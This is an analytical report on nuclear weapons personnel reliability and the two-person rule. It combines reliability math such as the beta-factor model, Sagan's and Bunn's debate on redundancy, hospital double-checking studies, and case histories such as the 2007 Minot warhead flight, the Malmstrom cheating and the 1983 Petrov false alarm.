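In 2014, after scandals that included cheating by missile officers, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. They produced 17 recommendations on personnel reliability, and the Defense Department and the services made several changes:

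- They reduced the requirements to nine essential elements, including medical evaluation, a personal interview and continuous monitoring.
- They made the commander solely accountable for judging fitness, and dropped a rule that had required temporary decertification as soon as damaging information arrived.
- They inspected units every 24 months instead of every 18, and replaced most file checks with interviews and discussions of imagined cases.
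- The Air Force set up a central office to do the paperwork for people entering the program.
- From February 2016, Air Force guards had to meet one set of standards for carrying weapons, instead of meeting those and the reliability program's separately.

CBRNE Central reported that Hagel also barred inspectors from questioning medical professionals' judgements. This should make doctors less defensive, but it removes a check on careless ones.

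There is little evidence that the reforms helped. Officials at one missile or bomber wing told GAO in 2017 that people had become more comfortable disclosing their own problems and mistakes. The reformers wanted this result, but the account comes from a single wing that had recently undergone the new kind of inspection. The Air Force had also tried the new guard standards at six bases and judged them adequate, but it had not yet studied their effects when GAO asked.

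In GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), guards and their leaders said they generally liked the new standards but worried about paperwork and about having fewer people available for duty. The units chose which guards GAO interviewed, so the most critical ones may not have taken part. GAO also found morale surveys too unreliable to measure progress because of data errors, missing answers and low response rates. The reforms probably reduced pointless work, but it is still unclear whether they led more people to admit serious problems.

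### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

While the Defense Department was carrying out these reforms, a group of airmen at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming bought, sold and used LSD. The base operates a third of the country's 400 land-based nuclear missiles. Most of the airmen belonged to two squadrons that guarded the weapons and the missile complex, so many had probably needed certification under the program. CBS News' *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD* carried the account by the Associated Press, which obtained the court records.

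The ring was active from 2015 until early 2016. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse anyone of taking drugs on duty, and an Air Force spokesman said several checks kept impaired airmen from working. But one user, Kyle Morrison, admitted that while on LSD he could not have responded to a recall for a nuclear security emergency.

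The first screening failed in Morrison's case. He had taken LSD in high school, which could have kept him out of the Air Force. He said that his recruiter advised him to lie about it and told him that such lies were normal. The reliability program also gives people a reason to lie, because it bans anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks.

Drug testing could not make up for the lie, because the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard tests in December 2006, after finding only four positive results in 2.1 million samples over three years. The decision was reasonable on cost, but it meant that routine tests would not detect an easily available drug.

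Peer reporting also failed, because many of the colleagues who should have reported the drug use were taking part in it. Their shared drug use also makes the earlier calculation about random pairs too optimistic for a case like this, since drug users who seek each other out in the same squadrons are much more likely to end up as partners than chance would suggest.

Harris, the airman said to have led the ring, had told the others never to mention it on social media. In March 2016 one of them posted a video of himself smoking marijuana, which gave investigators a lead. When they questioned Morrison, he confessed and became an informant, and he helped them gather evidence against ten other airmen.

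## How much does a second checker reduce error?

Screening makes each partner less likely to fail, but the value of a pair also depends on whether the partners fail together. Suppose each of two checkers misses an error once in 100 times. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error once in 10,000 times, a hundredfold improvement on one person. If a tenth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as a misprint in the manual both are using, both miss the error about 11 times in 10,000, an improvement of only about ninefold.

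### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have used this calculation, the beta-factor model, since the 1970s. Let p be the chance that one checker misses an error, and β the share of those misses that come from a shared cause. Then:

chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both checkers fail, and the second is the probability that both fail independently. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, so the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the remaining risk. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide to reliability software, omits the second term.

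The table shows how many errors in a million would get past everyone if each checker misses 1 percent.

| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | One checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 198 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 3,049 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 5,000 |

Once β reaches 0.1, a third checker reduces error very little, because the shared cause makes that person fail too. Any number of checkers can improve on one person by at most a factor of 1/β. Halving the shared causes helps much more than adding a third checker, cutting the two-checker figure from 1,081 to about 590.

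The model relies on several simplifying assumptions. In ReliaSoft's *The Parametric Models for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, β is a constant fraction of each component's chance of failure, and in PTC's guide a shared cause always makes the whole group fail. According to *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides by the reliability engineer Rausand, many models of this type also treat the components as identical and assume that removing one leaves the others' failure rates unchanged. This last assumption is reasonable for pumps but doubtful for people, who may check more carefully when they know that nobody else is checking.

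Rausand recommends looking for shared causes of failure by checking for similarities, including the same procedures, staff, software, environment and location. Two officers in a launch centre share most of these, and two AI reviewers running on the same model would share their whole way of judging.

### Sagan's argument that safeguards can backfire

In the beta-factor model, a second checker may be nearly useless but is never harmful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, however, the political scientist Sagan (2004) argued that extra safeguards can do harm. He was writing after the September 2001 attacks, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites.

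One danger of adding a component is that it can itself cause the whole system to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an airliner. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine also had a 1-in-100 chance of failing on a flight, far higher than the real rate, an aircraft would crash on 1.0 percent of flights with one engine, 0.8 percent with two, and 1.2 percent with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

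An extra guard who secretly works for the attackers can make a weapon less secure, just as an extra engine that catches fire can bring down a plane. Similarly, a second technician can stop a colleague from tampering with a warhead but is also one more person with access to it.

People may also work less carefully because they have a backup. Sagan called this social shirking, and psychologists usually call it social loafing. Unlike a backup pump, a backup guard knows there is another guard and may leave the job to them. Suppose two checkers rely on each other so much that each misses 10 percent of errors instead of 1 percent. Even if their misses are independent, the pair misses 1 percent of errors, the same as one careful checker working alone.

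Sagan's third problem was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. He wrote that child poisonings rose after the United States required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet. He saw the same mistake in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket, warned that cold weather might keep the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers there wanted to delay the launch, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold made both rings less resilient, and the joint failed.

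Other explanations of the Challenger decision are compatible with Sagan's. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture that accepted risks unless somebody proved them extreme. But one of the managers later said they had asked what would happen if the first ring failed, and "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". So the backup was part of their reasoning, even if other pressures made them readier to accept it.

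### When more people do help

Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan gave a warning rather than a measurement, and that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were. He then showed how much the results depended on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn instead had each added guard reduce everyone's current effectiveness by 15 percent, or by 5 percent.

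The table works out the three versions, counting the force as successful unless every guard fails.

| Guards | Sagan: lose 15 points each time | Bunn: lose 15 percent each time | Bunn: lose 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the gentler versions more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, though that is only weak evidence that large forces work. The dispute matters less than it seems for the two-person rule, because a second person helps in all three versions, and two is the best number even under Sagan's assumptions.

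More people can also make each person more effective. Guards at some American nuclear power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought they would be more likely to fight if they had a chance of winning. A small guard force may also have too few people to apply a two-man rule to its own critical tasks. But Bunn accepted that expanding a force quickly could backfire in ways Sagan had not listed, through longer hours, shorter training and weaker background checks. Interviews suggested that this was already happening at some plants.

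Bunn suggested getting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with equipment similar to laser tag. These tests would probably understate shirking, since guards who know they are being tested have a reason to pay attention.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He divided related failures into those with an outside cause that affects several components and those that spread from one component to another. The two kinds need different remedies in a launch crew. A false order reaches both officers from outside, so the remedy is a separate source of information. If one officer bullies the other into turning a key, the failure spreads within the pair, and something like the wall that the 1961 Minuteman committee proposed might help.

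Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, worked out when an added component is worth having, based on how common shared failures are, how many components the system already has and what another one costs. They considered general criticism of redundancy misguided and thought engineers should focus on reducing the shared causes. The beta-factor figures support that advice when β is around 0.1 or more, but when β is 0.01, a third checker still halves the number of missed errors.

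*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) attempts to test Sagan's three claims by simulation. In its model, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. As the force outgrows their ability to supervise it, infiltrators get in more easily, security falls, and the managers hire still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to an infiltrator. The model's assumptions are based mostly on Sagan's own, so the results show that his argument is coherent but not how often a real guard force would get into this spiral.

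Ghaffarzadegan also mentions that the engineer George Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy unless each guard can do the whole job. The American two-person rule answers this objection because it requires both partners to know the task.

### Do two people resist a machine's mistakes better than one?

Automated instruments are a common source of shared error, because everyone in a control room or cockpit may rely on the same display. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, and commission errors, in which they follow the machine's advice although other instruments contradict it.

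In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks with an automated aid, and varied the participants' instructions and training. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice when other information on display contradicted it (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

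In beta-factor terms, the crews behaved as if β were close to 1 for these errors. The other instruments could have exposed the aid's wrong advice, but the second person apparently did little to check them independently. In parallel experiments with students and professional pilots, the bias persisted in crews despite improved displays and explicit training to verify the automation, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

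The automated aid still helped when it worked. In the NASA report *Automation*, on events where the aid made no error, participants who had it responded correctly 88.67 percent of the time, compared with 83.68 percent for those without it. But participants without the aid were better at noticing the events it missed, which is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions, not just carelessness.

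Feeling accountable may reduce errors more than having a second person present. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type pilots in simulated flights, telling some of them that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had not been there, so two people agreeing afterwards about what they saw is weaker evidence than it seems.

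### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals provide far more data on double-checking than nuclear forces do. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it, and observers can compare the dose with the patient's records. The consequences of an error are very different, but in both settings the second person checks a routine step that is usually correct and has to stay alert for the rare time that it isn't.

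Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies that met their criteria. Of the three they rated as good quality, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence of a benefit.

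The individual results are more encouraging than that conclusion might suggest, though each has weaknesses:

- In a Finnish hospital, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56 percent lower with a double check, but nobody had assigned the checks at random.
- In an Australian trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, wards switched between single and double checks over 46 weeks. Errors were 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The researchers relied partly on voluntary reports, and errors declined in every ward during the trial.
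- In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues with 43 pairs of nurses, the double-check group caught a wrong dose 33 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the single-check group. For a wrong drug the figures were 100 and 54 percent. But the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may always be more careful with insulin, which the double-check group had.

In the Australian trial, the second nurse apparently prevented about 29 percent of the errors that would have reached patients with a single check, which implies a β of about 0.7. That figure combines shared causes, inattention and errors that no bedside check could catch, so it isn't a clean measure of dependence. Still, the reduction was far smaller than the hundredfold reduction calculated for two independent checkers.

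Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied how nurses double-check medication in practice. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. Another 92.5 percent were "primed," meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer, for example by announcing the dose before the other had worked it out. The remaining 6.5 percent were incomplete or missing.

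Where the hospital required a double check, checking made no statistically significant difference to errors. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error with and without the check, was 0.89, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21, so the real effect could be a useful reduction or a small increase. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well those work. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

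Double checks did seem to help when nurses chose to do them. Nurses checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses than for the rest. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a specific doubt and want a real answer. More careful nurses may also ask for checks more often, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

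Two simulation studies show how double-checks can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that the nurses' double-checks could have caught reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step but didn't recognise the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. They checked the dose most often, but only 48 percent of them did so.

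*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, reports that nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms or the lack of a second nurse, and that some think the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a signature on the form doesn't mean the nurses checked independently. A junior nurse may also defer to a senior one instead of correcting them.

The weak results have led to opposite conclusions. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites Koyama and colleagues as having found double-checking ineffective, which overstates their conclusion. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies were lacking, but defended the judicious use of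 independent checks. ISMP's position fits the evidence better. Routine primed checks probably prevent few errors for the time they take, while independent checks are promising but largely untested on real wards.

### What makes a second check informative

The second checker needs information that the first one's mistake hasn't affected. A nurse who reads the same wrong prescription can confirm only that her colleague read it correctly. The two officers at a Thor missile site were better placed because their orders came from different governments. Separate copies of the information don't help if one office produced both from the same faulty data.

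Each checker should also reach a judgement before hearing the other's. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, nurses found both planted errors more often with independent checks than with primed ones. A Minuteman deputy who repeats each character of a code as the commander reads it aloud is doing a primed check. This will catch a slip of the tongue, but the deputy may hear the character that both of them expect. The check would be safer if each officer decoded the message and wrote down the result before they compared.

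Another advantage of judging separately is that supervisors can tell whether it is happening. If two people each independently make mistakes on 1 percent of tasks, their answers should differ on about 20 of every 1,000 tasks. A pair that reports no disagreements in 1,000 tasks is either much more accurate than that or not checking separately.

Noticing an error doesn't help if the checker can't stop the work. Suppose one checker detects 90 percent of errors but speaks up about only half of them. That checker stops 45 percent of errors, fewer than one who detects 60 percent and always speaks up. A second key lets its holder stop the act directly, while a signature added afterwards comes too late to do so.

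The checker must also be able to stop the work without being punished for a false alarm. Suppose a needless stop always brings a reprimand, while letting an error through brings the same reprimand only one time in ten, because errors usually go untraced. Someone who cares only about avoiding reprimands will keep quiet unless at least 91 percent sure that something is wrong. Most real warning signs are much less certain. Checkers should still be held accountable for failing to look, since the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues who felt responsible for their own performance were also the ones who checked.

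## What went wrong when the checks were in place?

Nuclear forces publish nothing comparable to the hospital figures on how often a second person catches a mistake, so the evidence comes mostly from individual failures that became public. Two people working together can skip a check, get used to breaking a rule, make an honest mistake, or believe the same false information. There is at least one well-documented case of each.

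### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The Air Force was retiring its Advanced Cruise Missiles. Technicians at Minot replaced the warheads with inert payloads, and bombers then carried the missiles to Barksdale on two pylons, racks that held six missiles each. One of the pylons on this flight still had its warheads.

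The mix-up began when planners at Minot swapped one pylon for another whose parts were closer to expiring. Technicians prepared the replacement. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the movement plan showed the swap, but the documents crews used daily still listed the original. The Air Force's own inquiry, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (2007), found that supervisors came to planning meetings with blank notebooks and relied on slides made by a very junior airman.

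Live and inert missiles look the same from outside, so someone has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read a label to tell them apart. The first two people into a storage shelter were supposed to do this together, for every missile there, before any other work began. Several other people then had to verify the load. The times below come from Raaberg and from the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007).

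| When | Who had to check, and what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:49–9:12 a.m., 29 August | The crew opening the shelter: every missile inside | They had the live pylon out in 23 minutes, though a full check takes about 45 |
| Before towing | The tow driver: the payloads on the pylon | The driver hitched up the trailer without checking |
| About 9:25 a.m. | The munitions control centre: the pylon's status in a database | The controller approved the move without looking it up |
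| At the bomber | The aircraft's crew chief: the payloads | The crew chief accepted the load without verifying them |
| Morning of 30 August | The bomber's radar navigator: all twelve missiles | The navigator looked at one missile, on the inert pylon |
| Evening of 30 August | The receiving crew at Barksdale: the payloads | They found the warheads |

The two-person check failed first. The sergeant in charge said he had told two others to do it. One of them, who was new to the job, denied this and said he had never done such a check. A driver who saw nobody using a flashlight apparently just asked whether the pylon was "good to go", and someone said yes. The pylon also lacked the paper signs that marked the other one as a ferry load, but nobody noticed.

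The chief of the maintenance bay came closest to stopping the move. While the crew was at the shelters, she phoned a supervisor to say that the pylon had never been through her shop and was not ready. He called the crew, whose chief told him he was looking at the wrong schedule. The supervisor then checked another schedule and a whiteboard, which both matched what the crew had said, and he never called her back. But someone had copied the whiteboard from notes on the mistaken slides, so it repeated their error. Among them, only the bay chief knew what had happened to the pylon.

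The Barksdale squadron sent the smallest crew its flight manual allowed, without the second weapons-qualified navigator who would have shared the inspection at the aircraft. Some members of the squadron thought it had developed a habit of spot-checking.

The bomber stood on the flight line at Minot overnight and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, for another nine hours at Barksdale. The mistake was discovered about 35 hours after the pylon left its shelter. Senator Carl Levin said it took more than 36 hours, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

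Major General Richard Newton told reporters that the weapons had been secure the whole time. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, describes the bomber as unguarded at both bases. Both may be partly right, because the aircraft was on a protected military airfield but had no special nuclear guard. The two-person rule had probably lapsed too, since nobody applies it to a load they think is inert.

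Several other safeguards worked. The missiles had no electrical power, the crew could not have armed or launched them, and nobody had compromised their codes. But the crew could have dropped the missiles in an emergency without knowing that they carried warheads. The receiving crew at Barksdale ended the episode by following the procedure.

Minot's maintenance staff prepared the flight and a Barksdale aircrew flew it. Raaberg thought that each base would have caught the other's mistake. Barksdale's maintenance staff worked from a single schedule and would have noticed the wrong pylon. Minot's aircrews flew with full crews and had trained for these flights, including how to check each payload.

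If each of the four groups that handled the pylon before take-off independently skipped its payload check once in 100 times, all four would skip it once in 100 million times. But if each group skipped the check half the time because it believed ferry loads were harmless, all four would skip it about once in 16 times.

Time-saving habits had made the checks easier to skip. The Defense Science Board found that crews had begun hitching up trailers while the inspection was still going on. Some did not think an instruction to "verify" a payload required a physical check. Crews had once signed for bomber weapons by serial number at every handover, which meant the person signing had to get the number from the weapon. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for missile warheads.

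The evidence suggests the problem was wider than Newton said when he called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. Other crews the Defense Science Board spoke to were also confused about the rules, and a sergeant on the storage crew had failed a surprise test of the same payload check two months before the flight. Announced inspections revealed less. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. Raaberg suggested that units prepared their best people to meet the inspectors and kept the others out of sight.

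In 2008, the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, linked the flight to a mistaken shipment of missile components to Taiwan in 2006 and described a "serious erosion" of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. That description summarised earlier investigations, so it adds little independent evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* complained that the task force had moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons.

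The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily decertified 90 people. Raaberg recommended storing inert and live missiles in separate shelters and testing every missile for radiation before it left the storage area. The radiation test would be a more independent check than another signature because the reading does not depend on the schedule or what the crew expects.

### Cheating and open blast doors

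In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Four officers were at the centre of the ring. *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) put the number under investigation at 100. The formal inquiry reviewed 88 cases, substantiated 79 and cleared nine officers. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

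According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of the 79 officers had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it. Messages on the officers' phones suggested that the cheating had gone on from November 2011 to November 2013.

Investigators discovered the cheating by accident while searching phones for evidence of drug use. It might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to the official report cited in Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*.

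The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders sometimes chose whom to promote by scores alone, so officers felt they needed 100. The official report, as quoted by the Observer-Reporter, faulted leaders for demanding high scores while "tacitly condoning" rule-bending. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. He may well have been right, but the scores could not confirm it because officers had cheated.

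If commanders had paired the 190 officers at random, about 17 percent of crews would have had both members among the 79, and about half would have had exactly one. Many uninvolved officers must therefore have spent long shifts beside someone who was cheating, though some may not have known about it. The five who knew and kept quiet are better evidence that witnesses do not always report what they see.

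Wilson found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. His inquiry included focus groups there, and he had asked every crew member to disclose any disqualifying information. This was a weak test because it relied on people to report themselves. The scandal did not enable anyone to launch a missile, since the crews still needed codes from outside. The Air Force brought in officers from the other bases to keep Malmstrom's missiles on alert, removed nine of the wing's leaders, and accepted its commander's resignation.

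Air Force rules forbid leaving the blast door open while one officer sleeps, and in 2013 the Air Force punished two launch crews for doing so. *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (Starr, 2013) reports that in the April case, at Minot, an officer had left the door open to receive a food delivery. *Air Force Officers Trusted With Nuke Launch Keys Left Blast Door Open* (Associated Press) adds that one of the Minot officers admitted doing the same thing "a few" times before.

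In the other case, at Malmstrom in May, a maintenance worker entered the launch centre and found the deputy asleep with the door open. The deputy denied it at first, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. Officials with direct knowledge of missile operations told the Associated Press that crews had broken the rule many more times without getting caught.

Partners can quite easily come to treat a violation as normal. The first time, breaking the rule saves some trouble and nothing bad happens. An officer who objects has to spend the rest of a 24-hour shift with an annoyed colleague, and an intruder 100 feet underground seems very unlikely. An officer who goes along can't report the violation later without admitting to taking part. Either officer may pass the habit on to their next partner. Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a similar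 process at NASA before the Challenger accident.

The habit grows stronger when violations are rarely caught. If commanders catch one violation in 100, a crew that breaks the rule 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of never being caught. Changing partners helps only if some of the new partners have not picked up the habit. Visitors are a better check, and a visitor reported the violation at Malmstrom.

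Before reaching the blast door, an intruder would have had to get past guards and cameras and take an elevator controlled from a building above ground. Since 1977, an intruder who reached the launch centre would also have lacked the missiles' unlock code. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, also worried about the secret codes kept inside. He told the Associated Press that if an intruder had compromised them, the military might have had to cancel codes across the whole strategic arsenal, and the president might have been unable to order a launch until it issued new ones.

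### The dropped socket at Damascus

On the evening of 18 September 1980, a maintenance team was working on a Titan II missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. Two airmen stood on a platform beside the missile, preparing to add pressure to one of its tanks. As Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control*, one of them was using a ratchet instead of the torque wrench the instructions required. A heavy socket came off the ratchet, fell 70 or 80 feet, bounced, and pierced the missile's fuel tank.

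Fuel vapour filled the silo. At about three the next morning the missile exploded, killing Senior Airman David Livingston and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate or release radioactive material.

The second airman was present, as the rules required, and neither man meant any harm. The second airman could have objected to the wrong tool before work began, but nobody could have caught the socket once it slipped. A tool tied to the platform, or a cover over the gap beside the missile, would have stopped it even if nobody had noticed the danger. Working in pairs also put a second person at risk that night, when Livingston and another man went into the complex to measure the vapour.

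The warhead's design prevented a much worse disaster, but engineered safeguards can also come close to failing. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, five of the six safety devices on one of its bombs failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A second person in the aircraft could not have affected whether the sixth device worked.

### Training data at NORAD and sunlight on clouds

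At Minot and Damascus the partner could have looked at the weapon or the tool, but people who watch for missile attacks depend on their instruments. On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack. A technician had put a training tape with an attack scenario into an operational computer, a mix-up much like the one behind the false emergency broadcast of 1971.

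Within minutes, missile crews went on their highest alert and bombers prepared for take-off. The president's emergency command aircraft took off without President Jimmy Carter. NORAD had passed the warning to other command posts, so a second officer at any of them would have seen the same warning.

After six minutes the warning satellites, a separate source of data, had still not confirmed any launches, so officials decided that no immediate action was necessary. The officers on duty would have had trouble spotting the error from the display alone, because the attack it showed looked just like the ones they had trained for.

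On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Relations were already tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and the satellite seemed to be working properly. Although he could not be certain, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had caused the false alarm.

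Petrov's reasoning was sound. Suppose a satellite falsely reports a five-missile attack once a year, the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 100, and only 1 attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles. There would then be about 10,000 false alarms of this kind for every real one.

The same reasoning would have been much less reassuring in 1979, because the training tape showed an attack of the expected size. If a convincing full-scale false alarm happens once in 20 years, and the yearly chance of attack is again 1 in 100, only about five such alarms are false for every one that is real, so the American officers needed a second sensor to check the warning.

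Two obedient officers in Petrov's place would probably have reported an attack. The procedure was to confirm that the satellite was working, which it was, so a second officer would have confirmed the same thing. To be useful, the second officer would have needed permission to question whether the warning made sense, or another source of data.

It is less clear what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in one place that procedure called for him to recommend a launch, and in another that it called for him to report an attack. The second version fits the job of a warning centre better. His superiors and the country's leaders would still have had to decide what to do. In 1995, Russian leaders watched a Norwegian research rocket on their terminals and did not order a launch. Petrov therefore removed a serious danger, but a report from him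 would not have started a war by itself.

American officers had also relied on the wider situation to judge a warning in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack hard to believe.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. No second source was available to check the report, because the other radars that should have covered the area were not operating. NORAD learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded.

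Checking several sources can also mislead people who think the sources are more independent than they are. On 24 November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact with both the Greenland radar and NORAD. Officers thought the two links were unlikely to fail together by chance, so they feared an attack and told the whole alert force to prepare for take-off. A single telephone switch in Colorado had cut both links, although AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were separate. The alert ended after a bomber flying over Greenland made contact with the radar station.

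A shared fault can disable a check without setting off an alarm, as bad air may have done aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. In October 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off contact with 50 missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming for nearly an hour. Blair pointed out that during that time the launch centres could not detect or cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. No crew in the squadron could therefore use its veto over the others. Nobody is known to have attempted a launch, and the base could still monitor the missiles' physical security.

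### Why a clean record is weak evidence

No unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon is known, but a record of about 65 years is too short to show that the risk is very low. If the chance were 4.5 percent a year, 65 years would still pass without an unauthorised use about one time in 20. At 1 percent a year, that would happen about half the time. The record is therefore evidence against a high risk, but it can't distinguish well between a risk of 1 in 100 a year and one of 1 in 10,000.

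It is also hard to tell how much the two-person rule has helped to prevent unauthorised use. There is no known unauthorised use of an American nuclear weapon from before the rule or since, so there is no decline to measure. Locks, screening and central control of codes came into use within a few years of the rule, and very few people may ever have wanted to misuse a weapon.

Prevented acts leave little evidence. Someone who thinks about tampering with a weapon but gives up because a partner is watching may never mention it. A partner who talks a colleague out of something may not report it, or the unit may record it as an ordinary discipline problem. The sergeant's 1958 threat to shoot at a bomb did not appear in the news until 1962.

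In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on how to study the risk of nuclear use, Bennett counts thirteen known close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. He treats this count as a lower bound because people have strong reasons to hide close calls, top leaders may never hear of them, and operators may not realise they nearly caused one. If the receiving crew at Barksdale had also skipped its check, for example, the Minot flight would have looked like another successful ferry mission until somebody opened the missiles or checked the inventory.

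Official counts of violations have the same problem, because a low count may mean either that crews follow the rule or that nobody checks. An Air Force spokesman said the two blast-door cases were the only ones punished in at least two years, but one of the punished officers had committed the same violation several times before.

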